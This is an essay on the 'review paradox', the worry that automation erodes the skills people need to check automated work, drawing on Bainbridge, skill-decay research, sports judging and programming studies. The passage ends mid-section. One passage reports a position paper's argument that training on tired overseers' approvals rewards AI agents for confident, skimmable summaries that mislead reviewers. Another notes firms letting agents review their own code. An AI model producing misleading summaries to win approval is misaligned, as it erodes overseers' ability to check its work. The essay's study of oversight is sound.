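# Skill atrophy and the review paradox: can people judge work they no longer practise producing?

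## What is the review paradox?

The review paradox is the claim that automation erodes the skill people need to check automated work. It concerns jobs in which a machine now produces much of the work, such as code, marked-up scans or draft contracts, and a person reviews it, judging whether it is correct and good enough to use. If people learn to judge such work by producing it, a tool that produces it for them also takes away the practice that made them good judges.

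Software engineers now meet this problem daily. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studied its own staff in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). One engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it from scratch. Their ability to judge Claude's code presumably comes from the years they spent writing code themselves. A senior colleague said they knew what a right answer should look like because they had learned software engineering "the hard way", and that they would worry more if they were starting out now. In *Stack Underflow*, an engineer's essay on the same change, Malouf (2026) asks, "how can I manage what I'm forgetting how to do myself?"

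By late 2026, review was delaying work in many firms. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. About 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it had a commercial interest in the first finding.

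### From the control room to the coding agent

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the argument its classic form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mostly about industrial process plants. Designers who regarded the operator as unreliable automated whatever they could, which left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. The irony is that both jobs need abilities that the automation removes.

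Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, but one who has only been watching may overshoot and make the process oscillate. They may then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own correction is causing the oscillation. Bainbridge argued that an operator who takes over needs more skill than average, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

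To diagnose the fault, an operator needs to know how the plant behaves. People recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often. In Bainbridge's view, they acquire it only through use and feedback, so they mostly don't retain what they are taught in a classroom without practice. The operator also needs a current picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to intervene suddenly has no such picture and decides on minimal information.

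Bainbridge found the more serious irony in asking operators to monitor the automated system. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. Even an attentive operator would still have what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because the operator must judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable when designers installed it to make those decisions better than the operator does.

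Not all of this applies to a person reviewing code or contracts. Bainbridge's operators had to act, sometimes within seconds, whereas a reviewer usually only has to judge and often has hours to do it. Bainbridge granted that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". So not knowing the current state of the work should be less of a problem for a code reviewer than for a pilot, but losing long-term knowledge is a problem for both. The paper is less definite than its later readers about whether monitoring itself requires the operator's skill. It sums up the problem as a task that only someone already in control of the process can do, yet its remedy for a monitor who does not know what correct behaviour looks like is "either special training or special displays".

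Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, found 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper by late 2016. Strauch also points to an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which operators detected a system's failures better while controlling it by hand than while monitoring automation. This result fits Bainbridge's account, but the experiment compared two ways of working, not the same people before and after years of disuse.

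Anthropic's December 2025 study gave the worry a new name, the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that heavy use may wear away. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), on how to divide tasks between people and AI agents, gives a similar warning and cites Bainbridge. So does *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight.

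The most sweeping version is *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026), a position paper about agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. Its thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person overseeing an agent has to follow plans, tool calls and outputs that arrive faster than anyone can read them, while also doing their own work. Overseers fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. As they weigh evidence less often, they get worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues add a step that is not in Bainbridge. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, training can reward agents for confident, skimmable summaries, which give the next overseer even less to go on.

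Some critics of the paper expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that people need critical judgement to read an explanation, and that this judgement is declining. Other critics think well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that regulations and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that AI trained on human ratings inherits the raters' weaknesses.

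Mitchell and colleagues' slogan is stronger than the paradox requires. They hold that overseeing work actively damages skill, but review will get worse even if overseeing only fails to maintain it. Much of their evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and some of it concerns fatigue and lapses of attention, which a break might cure.

### The argument in five premises

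Stripped of its settings, the argument runs:

1. Reviewing a piece of work well takes a certain skill, and much of it is producing skill, the ability to do the work oneself without automation.
2. People build this skill, and keep it, by producing.
3. Automation takes the producing away from them.
4. Reviewing alone does not maintain the skill.
5. Nothing else can take the skilled reviewer's place.

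All five are matters of degree, and each could turn out false in one trade and true in another.

The claim that reviewing work draws on the skill of producing it would be wrong if people who cannot do the work found as many of its faults as people who can. This is clearly the case for some work. For example, someone who could never write a sorting program can still see whether a list is in alphabetical order. How much professional work can be checked without the skill to produce it is an open question.

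Skill would not depend on producing work if people kept it through long idle periods, or if they could build it equally well through study and simulation. One Anthropic engineer held a similar view, admitting to being rusty but expecting that the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". If relearning is quick, the loss matters only in emergencies that leave no time for it.

The review paradox assumes that automation takes away people's practice at producing work. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer has changed since 2025. In August of that year, more than half of Anthropic's surveyed staff said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, which left them plenty of practice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, describes effort shifting from writing code to deciding what to delegate and what to approve. The assumption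 would fail in any workplace where people still did a fair share of the work unaided, whether by choice or because the rules required it.

The premise about reviewing is the least obvious of the five, because review is also a kind of practice. A model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), which builds on work by Singh and colleagues, shows how much hangs on it. Suppose that a person learns only from cases where they are engaged and the AI fails, and that skill erodes whenever they are not engaged. Then to hold their skill steady they must stay engaged in at least a share

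h = γ / (φπ + γ)

of all cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of erosion. Let erosion run at a tenth of the speed of learning. With an AI that fails one time in five, the person must engage with 33% of cases. With one that fails one time in fifty, they must engage with 83%, because a reliable machine offers so few mistakes to learn from. Now let checking a *correct* output teach half as much as catching a wrong one. At the same failure rate of one in fifty, the required share drops from 83% to about 16%. So the premise would fail if reviewers learned a good deal from sound work, and a study could find out by following people who only review and testing their unaided performance over time.

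The last premise would be false wherever tests, formal proofs, a second AI or a safe shutdown protected users as well as a skilled person does. Many firms already act as if it were false. In the survey Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Relying on a substitute does not show that it works, and Bainbridge's question about the broken alarm applies here too, because somebody has to notice when the substitute fails.

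In the review paradox, people need the old skill to check the new work, whether or not they ever write code by hand again. Another Anthropic engineer objected that people who talk about getting rusty assume coding will someday go back to what it was, and "I don't think it will". That may be right about careers, but it doesn't affect the paradox.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Automation can leave people without a skill in two ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work from the start. Deskilling is the older term, which Bainbridge used for the reduction of an operator's job to monitoring. Recent medical writing pairs it with never-skilling, and *AI In Dental Education* associates never-skilling with training and deskilling with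 experienced clinicians. That commentary and Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, add a third term, "mis-skilling", in which people absorb the machine's errors into their own reasoning.

Greengrass applies the terms "deskilled" and "never-skilled" to individual "illness scripts", a doctor's mental outlines of how particular diseases present, so the distinction does not neatly separate senior doctors from junior ones. On that account, an experienced doctor could be deskilled in a disease they used to diagnose unaided and never-skilled in one that the AI has handled since the disease first appeared in the clinic.

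Bainbridge raised the second danger in 1983, warning that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A firm can therefore automate its junior work and see no harm from never-skilling for years, until the reviewers who learned their trade before the automation retire. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that the tasks beginners learn on are among those most likely to go to AI agents first.

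Deskilling and never-skilling also call for different tests. Researchers can detect deskilling by measuring the same people's unaided performance before and after they adopt a tool. People who never had the skill have no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers can detect never-skilling only by comparing people who trained with the tool to people who trained without it.

### Why worse reviewers need not mean worse work

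Suppose all five premises hold. It still does not follow that users get worse work. That depends on p, the share of work that is faulty before review, and on d, the detection rate, which is the share of faulty pieces that the reviewer catches. The escape rate, the share of all work that is faulty and passes review anyway, is

escape rate = p(1 − d).

If people get 10% of the pieces of code they write wrong (p = 10%) and practised reviewers catch 80% of the faulty pieces (d = 0.8), then 10% × 0.2 = 2% of all pieces reach users with a fault. If an AI writes the code instead and gets only 2% of pieces wrong, while reviewers whose skills have declined catch just 30% of the faulty ones, the escape rate is 2% × 0.7 = 1.4%. Users then receive fewer faulty pieces even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching them.

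But more faulty work reaches users when the share of faults that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the share of faulty work shrinks. In the example, faults fell fivefold and the share missed rose three and a half times. Even if reviewers had caught nothing, the share of faulty work reaching users would only have returned to 2%. If the AI had only halved the faults, to 5%, the same decline in reviewing would have let 3.5% through, and reviewers would have needed to catch at least 60% of faults to keep that figure from exceeding 2%. The error rate also varies between kinds of work. If an unfamiliar problem brings the AI's faults back to 10%, the weakened reviewers let 7% through, compared with 2% for the practised ones.

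The formula treats p and d as independent, but they probably are not. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same formula in a model where reviewers choose how long to look. A reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate spends less time looking as the AI improves. The work gets faster, but the escape rate stays level until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and cleaning up after an escaped one takes 600, the escape rate stays at about 0.85%. Lijo discusses making faults quicker to find. Running the model the other way, with a reviewer who has lost skill and needs ten minutes to find a fault, doubles the escape rate to about 1.7% for any AI that errs more often than that. Over-trust does more harm. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more accurate than it is can spend about 12 fewer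 minutes on a task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the cleanup of extra faults is counted.

Human checking skill can also decline when a machine helps with the checking. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that reviews work with an automated checker and decides how much human practice and training to pay for. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice and training. In their simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% in normal operation. If the checker breaks down after a long period of working well, the organisation with the weak checker still detects 75.0% of errors, while the one with the strong checker detects 21.5%. Averaged over normal operation and breakdowns, the strong checker still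 does better, with 8.8% of errors missed against 15.0%. Because these results come from a model with chosen parameters, they show that a sensible organisation could lose its checking skill this way, but not how often this happens. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reports a similar result for output in general, where more AI help can lower long-run productivity if the loss from deskilling outweighs the immediate gain.

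All these rates give every fault equal weight. Suppose instead that one fault in a hundred is severe and costs 500 times as much as an ordinary one, and that the AI removes only ordinary faults. The invented figures below apply the detection rates used above to 10,000 pieces of work.

| | Ordinary faults made | Ordinary faults escaping | Severe faults made | Severe faults escaping | All escapes | Total cost |
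|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People produce, practised reviewers (d = 0.8) | 990 | 198 | 10 | 2 | 200 | 1,198 |
| AI produces, weakened reviewers (d = 0.3) | 190 | 133 | 10 | 7 | 140 | 3,633 |

The escape rate falls from 2% to 1.4%, as before, and the cost triples. Lijo handles this by calculating how much harm each escaped fault must do before a tool stops being worth having. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks is worth having only if an escaped fault does less harm than the loss of 600 minutes. A wrong colour on a slide easily meets that condition, but a hole in a payment system may not.

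Rare faults are also hard to anticipate. Lijo calculates that an organisation that wants 95% confidence that its AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts must audit 352 drafts and find no errors. For a severe fault that occurs once in a thousand pieces of work, the same calculation requires about 3,000 clean audits, and the auditors would need the skill to recognise the fault.

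## Do people who can do the work judge it better?

The examples above assumed that reviewers get worse at catching faults. Whether this happens to real reviewers depends on the first two premises, that judging work draws on the skill of producing it and that people get this skill by producing. Sport offers the most direct tests, because researchers can easily find people who are licensed to judge a handspring but cannot do one. There is less evidence on professional work.

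### One skill or two?

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes the best-known argument that doing work and judging it are one skill. Its famous claim that incompetent people overrate themselves rests on a broader one, that the skills behind competence are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain". In the paper's example, someone who does not know the rules of grammar can neither write a correct sentence nor recognise an incorrect one.

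In one study, 84 Cornell students took a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later, the researchers invited back the bottom quarter (17 students) and the top quarter (19 students) and had each person mark five other students' tests. The top scorers' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, against 0.37 for the bottom scorers. Per test, the top scorers were out by a little under two questions and the bottom scorers by about three and a half. The weaker students were clearly worse reviewers, though their marks still tracked the true scores to some extent.

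The grammar test involved no writing, however. Participants saw sentences with a part underlined and decided whether that part was correct or which rewording should replace it. Kruger and Dunning therefore compared how well people judged sentences with how well they judged other people's judgements of the same sentences, and it would be surprising if these two abilities were not correlated. Their study of humour has the same limit, since the students rated jokes but did not write any.

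Kruger and Dunning's logic experiment is better evidence, because it changed people's skill. They gave 140 students ten puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. A random half then spent ten minutes on a training packet about such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Those with the training marked 9.3 out of 10 correctly on average, and those without it 6.3. The gap was widest in the bottom quarter, who had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles but believed they had solved 5.5. In that group, the trained students marked 9.3 answers correctly and the untrained students 3.5.

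This supports the first premise, since people who learned how to solve the puzzles became much better at checking answers to them. It fits less well with the second, because they learned from ten minutes of instruction, not long practice. However, a card puzzle depends on a single rule, and most professional work doesn't.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about overconfidence. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by 53 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by 23. Kruger and Dunning's results look much like this, as their bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile and guessed the 62nd. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because people who happen to do badly on a test will seem to overrate themselves. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical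 Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also argue that statistics can account for the effect.

In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 students and graduates puzzles about patterns of shapes. They measured skill on one set of puzzles and self-assessment on another, to remove the effect of a lucky or unlucky test, and asked for a confidence rating after each answer in the second set. The familiar Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared, but differences in self-insight did not cause it. Weak solvers were appropriately less confident than strong ones.

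This test supported the part of the theory that matters for review. The better people were at the puzzles, the better their confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones, with a correlation of about 0.66. McIntosh and colleagues regard this as unsurprising, because someone who lacks the information to find the right answer also lacks the information to tell whether their answer is right. They reject the idea that weak solvers also make poorer use of the information they do have.

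So the statistical objection undermines the claim that unskilled people are overconfident, but not the link between skill and judgement. This may even ease the review paradox slightly, since a reviewer who has lost skill might notice being unsure and ask for help. Still, in all these experiments, checking an answer more or less meant solving the problem again, and plenty of work can be checked with less effort than that.

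Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, take the opposing view. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) they distinguish "contributory expertise", which people need to do the work, from "interactional expertise", which people need to discuss it competently with those who do. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins acquired his by studying gravitational-wave physicists from the 1970s onward, without doing any of their physics.

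Collins, Evans and their colleagues test for this with an imitation game adapted from Alan Turing's. A judge with a particular expertise sends written questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell them apart. In experiments published in 2006, colour-blind people could generally pass as people with normal colour vision, having heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch were much worse at passing as people who have it, presumably because they rarely hear anyone discuss it. In another test, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions. Of nine physicists who compared the answers, seven could not tell who was who and two took Collins for the physicist.

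I'm sure many managers and editors work this way, judging proposals in fields where they have never done research.

But the imitation game tests conversation, not the ability to find mistakes in a piece of work. Someone could discuss the weaknesses of a detector fluently and still miss a wrong sign in a calculation. The tests show that people can pick up much of a field's sense of what is plausible without practising it, but not that they would catch as many mistakes as a practitioner. Acquiring interactional expertise also requires talking to practitioners, so if machines did nearly all of the work, newcomers would have few people to learn from.

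### Gymnastics judges who can do the skill

In 2012 Alexandra Pizzera had 58 gymnastics judges rate videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could do the skill themselves came significantly closer to the correct scores than those who could not. Pizzera (2015) explains in *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* that the correct scores came from detailed video analysis and from expert judges who could use replays and slow motion.

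Judges' ability to do the skill explained 26% of the variation in how well they judged. Adding their general experience as athletes, or their experience of watching or judging the sport, did not improve the prediction. This is the strongest evidence for the first premise in the gymnastics research, though it is oddly specific to one skill. But Pizzera did not assign the ability at random. Judges who can still do a difficult beam skill may also be younger or keener, and either could help them judge.

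A later study, *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018), did not find the same advantage. Pizzera, Möller and Plessner tracked the eyes of 35 judges as they scored 21 gymnasts on the vault. Judges with a higher licence scored more accurately than those with a lower one, but judges who could do the vault were no more accurate than those who couldn't. Being able to do the vault did affect where judges looked. The gaze of those who could do it resembled that of the highly licensed judges, except that they paid more attention to the gymnast's feet.

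The smaller sample probably doesn't explain the difference. If the effect had been as large on the vault as on the beam, and the judges had split about as evenly, a sample of 35 would have had nearly a 90% chance of detecting it. Perhaps the beam result overstated the effect, as first results often do, or perhaps knowing how a movement feels helps more on the beam than on the vault, which lasts only about four seconds.

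Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas (2012), in *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, compared experience of doing a vault with experience of watching it. One group was 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do a handspring on the vault, and the other was 23 sports students who could do one but had never judged. After seeing three examples with typical scores, both groups scored 20 vaults on a scale from zero to eight. They ranked the vaults in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87, but the students' scores were about a point lower on average. Heinen and colleagues concluded that experience of doing the vault is as useful for judging it as experience of watching it.

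That conclusion goes further than the data. The study had no group without either kind of experience, so anyone might have been able to rank the vaults fairly well. It also measured agreement between the groups rather than accuracy, and averaging the scores of 23 people hides a lot of individual error. The one-point gap also matters, because a reviewer has to decide whether work is good enough to use, and two reviewers who rank ten pieces of work identically can still disagree about how many should pass.

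The judges and students may have reached their scores differently. Nine measurements of particular moments in the vault, such as the speed at take-off, predicted the judges' scores well. The students' scores tracked how closely the whole movement resembled a model handspring. This contrast fits the judging rules, which draw attention to particular moments, but with only 20 vaults it could be partly chance.

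All three studies group people by whether they can do a skill, not by whether they still practise it. A judge who can do a beam skill may not have trained for years. Heinen and colleagues compared people who could do the vault with people who never could, so their study is better evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling. None of the studies followed judges as they stopped training, which a test of deskilling would require.

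### Learning to judge by doing, watching or judging

*Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* (Raab and Araújo, 2019) describes an experiment by Casile and Giese that gives the second premise unusually clean support. Blindfolded participants learned to walk awkwardly, with their arms out of step with their legs. Afterwards they were better at recognising the same movement in displays of only moving points of light, though they had never seen it while learning. Those who had learned it well also recognised it better than those who had learned it badly.

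Years of watching may not be a substitute for doing the work. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed ten professional players, ten expert watchers (coaches and sports journalists) and ten novices clips of free throws that stopped at different moments. Participants said whether the ball would go in, or that they did not know. Players were right 66.7% of the time, watchers 43.8% and novices 40.4%. Watchers gave a wrong answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for players.

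The players did better largely because they read the thrower's body, sometimes before the ball had left the hand. On the longest clips, which showed the ball close to the basket, every group made almost no errors. Predicting a shot also differs from assessing a finished one, and the percentages are rough because each group had ten people.

Pizzera describes a similar result from football. Renden and colleagues asked people to tell real fouls from dives. To separate the effect of watching the game from that of playing it, they included fans who used wheelchairs. Referees and players judged best, and the fans did no better than novices.

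People can also be skilled at a sport without being good at judging it. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study by Moore and colleagues of nine elite rugby referees, nine trainee referees and nine experienced players who had never refereed. Each watched ten scrums and chose between four decisions for each one. The referees were right 53–58% of the time and the players 39%, where guessing would give 25%. The players knew from experience what being in a scrum was like, but they had not learned to apply its laws to what they saw.

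People can also get better at judging by practising judging. In another study that Ziv and colleagues review, elite assistant referees judged possible offsides in 80 videos and 80 animations, and their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 78%. A control group of lower-ranked referees stayed at about 63%. The difference in rank makes the comparison unfair, but the gain fits the way some professions train. Radiologists, for instance, learn to read scans through practice.

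In *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that internationally licensed aerobic gymnastics judges scored more accurately than less experienced ones. The international judges had officiated for 14.5 years on average, compared with two for the others. The international judges were also 14 years older, at about 40, so the younger group would probably have scored more accurately if current physical ability mattered most. Yin and colleagues warn that comparing different people at one point in time cannot show that the years of judging caused the difference.

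Even judges with long experience miss many faults when they have too much to watch. Ziv and colleagues report a study in which judges scored groups of five rhythmic gymnasts performing at once. International judges reported about 40% of the errors, and national and novice judges about 20%.

The mix of experience that helps seems to vary by sport. When Pizzera and Raab surveyed 370 officials in Germany, officiating experience was the best predictor of performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline. Years of playing also helped predict performance in ice hockey and trampoline, while in football, experience of watching the sport was a better predictor than officiating experience. Pizzera and Raab measured performance with written exams and observers' evaluations, which are less objective than a score from slow-motion video.

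An experiment on whether practising an action improves people's judgement of it had mixed results. Over six weeks, one group of footballers practised faking fouls, a second watched them and a third did neither. Practising did not immediately improve the first group's judgement of ambiguous fouls, but they were more accurate in a later test. Pizzera reports this later gain, but elsewhere in the same review cites the study as a case where physical training did not improve perception.

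Taken at face value, the sport research supports only a weaker version of the second premise than the paradox needs. Doing the work is one good way to learn to judge it, and sometimes a better way than watching, but supervised practice at judging also works. People also have a physical feel for their own movements that has no obvious counterpart in code or contracts.

### Programmers, journal reviewers and managers

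Research on beginners suggests that reading and writing code are related but separable. Mike Lopez and colleagues, in *Relationships Between Reading, Tracing and Writing Skills in Introductory Programming* (2008), analysed students' answers in a first programming exam. Students had to trace code by working out by hand what it would do, explain in plain English what a piece of code was for, and write code. Marks for tracing and explaining together accounted for just under half of the variation in marks for writing.

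Raymond Lister, Colin Fidge and Donna Teague found in 2009 that students who wrote code reasonably well could usually also trace and explain it. This fits the first premise. But if students learn to trace and explain code before they can write it, some can read code they could not have written, which counts against the premise. General ability or hard work could also explain the link by raising marks in all three skills. And explaining a few lines of working code is much easier than finding a subtle fault in a large system, which is what a professional reviewer has to do.

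Ratings of journal reviewers can help show whether people review better with practice. In *Longitudinal Trends in the Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers* (2011), Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch analysed 14 years of ratings from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors scored each review from one to five. Across about 1,500 reviewers, scores fell by an average of 0.04 points a year. The decline was tiny, but scores should have risen if practice improved reviewing.

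The result counts against the idea that reviewing is enough to maintain reviewing skill, but it does not show that the reviewers lost skill. They may have become busier or put in less effort, or the editors may have become harder to please. An editor's rating also measures how useful a review seems, which is not the same as the share of a paper's errors that it finds. The study also does not separate reviewers who were still doing research from those who had stopped, a comparison needed to test the paradox.

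Amanda Goodall of Bayes Business School in London has studied whether organisations do better under leaders who know the core work. In a 2011 study of top-ranked US hospitals, Goodall found that hospitals with a doctor as chief executive had quality scores about 25% higher than hospitals run by other managers. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, Goodall also found that professional basketball teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players. Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Oswald reported in 2017 that employees whose boss could do the work if necessary were more satisfied with their jobs.

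Better judgement of other people's work might explain these results, but the studies don't isolate it. Successful hospitals may find it easier to recruit doctors as leaders, and a former star may attract better players or command more respect. If judgement is part of the explanation, the basketball result weakens the case for the deskilling half of the paradox. The coaches had stopped playing, in many cases years earlier, but what they had learned by playing was still useful.

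## How fast do unused skills fade?

The former basketball stars who coached well had kept something useful from their playing days, but that result doesn't show how much they had lost. Researchers who study skill decay try to measure this loss. Typically, people train in a task, take a test, go without practice for days or months, and take the test again. The loss is expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An average trainee who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

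### Losses over weeks and years

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that retested people after a period without practice, covering both mental and physical tasks. People retested within a day had lost nothing. Those retested later in the first week had already lost about one standard deviation, roughly the same as those who waited six months to a year. People who waited more than a year had lost about 1.3 standard deviations, so the loss did not rise steadily with time.

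In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Compared with the older analysis, the early loss almost disappeared and the loss after a year doubled. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results for each average in brackets. Its first row leaves out the older analysis's three same-day results.

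| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all tasks | Tatel, accuracy on movement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Memory for facts and rules may fade within days while memory for movements lasts, which would explain the difference in the first row. But the two analyses also drew on different sets of studies, and both columns are based on few results for gaps longer than three months.

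Arthur and colleagues round the loss after a year up to 1.4 standard deviations in their summary. A loss of that size means that the average person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. The summary instead describes the average person as performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound slight.

In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) analysed 1,344 results on movement skills. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

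These averages are a poor guide to any particular skill. In Tatel's dissertation, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results. Only 14 of the 493 gaps studied were longer than a year. Health care figures also vary a lot by task. According to the systematic review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, but skill at inserting a dialysis catheter lasts for a year.

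The same review points out that most of these studies test novices or recent graduates. An engineer who has written code for ten years has practised far beyond the point where such trainees stop. Psychologists call practice beyond first mastery "overlearning", and several older reviews rated it the most important protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak relation between overlearning and skill loss, but just 30 of their results included information about overlearning, and those covered a narrow range. A half-life of six months therefore probably overstates how fast an experienced engineer's skill declines. It may be about right for a junior who learned to debug in one course and then left debugging to an AI.

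### Mental skills and physical skills

Reviewing code or contracts is mental work, so the movement studies apply to it only loosely. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). They averaged over all lengths of disuse, so part of the difference could be due to longer gaps in the studies of mental tasks. Still, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, links heavier mental demands to greater loss. Airline pilots also seem to lose the mental skills of flying sooner than the manual ones.

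Tatel found that people kept complex movement skills better than simple ones, perhaps because the steps of a complex task are connected, so remembering one helps people remember the others. People also lost accuracy more slowly on real tasks than on artificial laboratory ones. Both findings are mildly reassuring about professional work, where tasks are real and usually complex.

Arthur and colleagues found that losses were only slightly smaller on tests of recognition, such as multiple choice, than on tests of recall (0.85 versus 0.96 standard deviations). Reviewers are therefore probably not spared much of the loss, even though recognising a mistake seems easier than producing a correct answer from memory. They also get less help than someone taking a multiple-choice test, because nobody lists the possible faults for them.

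In the 1998 analysis, accuracy declined far more than speed, with a loss of 1.00 for accuracy and 0.32 for speed. If the same is true of review, a reviewer who is out of practice might work almost as fast as before but miss more, which would be hard for a manager to spot. However, the newer analysis found a much smaller and statistically insignificant difference between accuracy and speed.

Occasional practice seems to slow skill loss considerably. Tatel found that when people had a few chances to use a skill between tests, they lost 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy per month, a large difference compared with the average monthly loss of 0.08. An engineer who still writes some code by hand may therefore keep much more skill than one who writes none. But the finding comes from comparing different studies, and the ones that allowed some practice may have differed in other ways.

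### Why lost skills come back quickly

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, partly because they rarely lose all of it. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and about 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, though the error figure could plausibly be anywhere between 25% and 92%.

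People also retain more than they can recall. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and timing how long he took to relearn them. After a month, relearning a list still took about a fifth less time than learning it the first time. In 1992 the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explained this by distinguishing how well a memory is stored from how easily a person can retrieve it at a given moment. In their theory, disuse makes a memory harder to retrieve but does not remove it from storage, so a little practice makes it accessible again.

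This supports the Anthropic engineer's view that rusty skills "could come back". The engineer has years of practice and could probably write good code again after a few weeks of coding.

Rusty review skills are harder to fix by relearning, because reviewers first have to notice that they need to relearn. An engineer who writes a program by hand soon finds out how rusty they are, but one who misses a fault in someone else's program usually doesn't find out until the fault causes trouble, and perhaps not even then. By that time they may have missed other faults too. Relearning also takes the practice that automation removed, so somebody has to set aside time for it. It doesn't help colleagues who never had the skill.

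Fast relearning can also hide a loss from researchers. If people attempt a task ten times in the second test and the researchers average the scores, the later attempts make up for a clumsy first one. Tatel and Ackerman argue that studies need to separate what people retained from what they relearned during the test. Partly because of such measurement problems, *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people keep after a period of disuse. The first attempt matters most for reviewers, because they don't get repeated tries at approving the same piece of work.

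### The accountants who lost their software

Training studies involve deliberate breaks from practice, but in an office, people may keep doing a job for years while software takes over the part that needs skill. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines an accounting firm where this happened.

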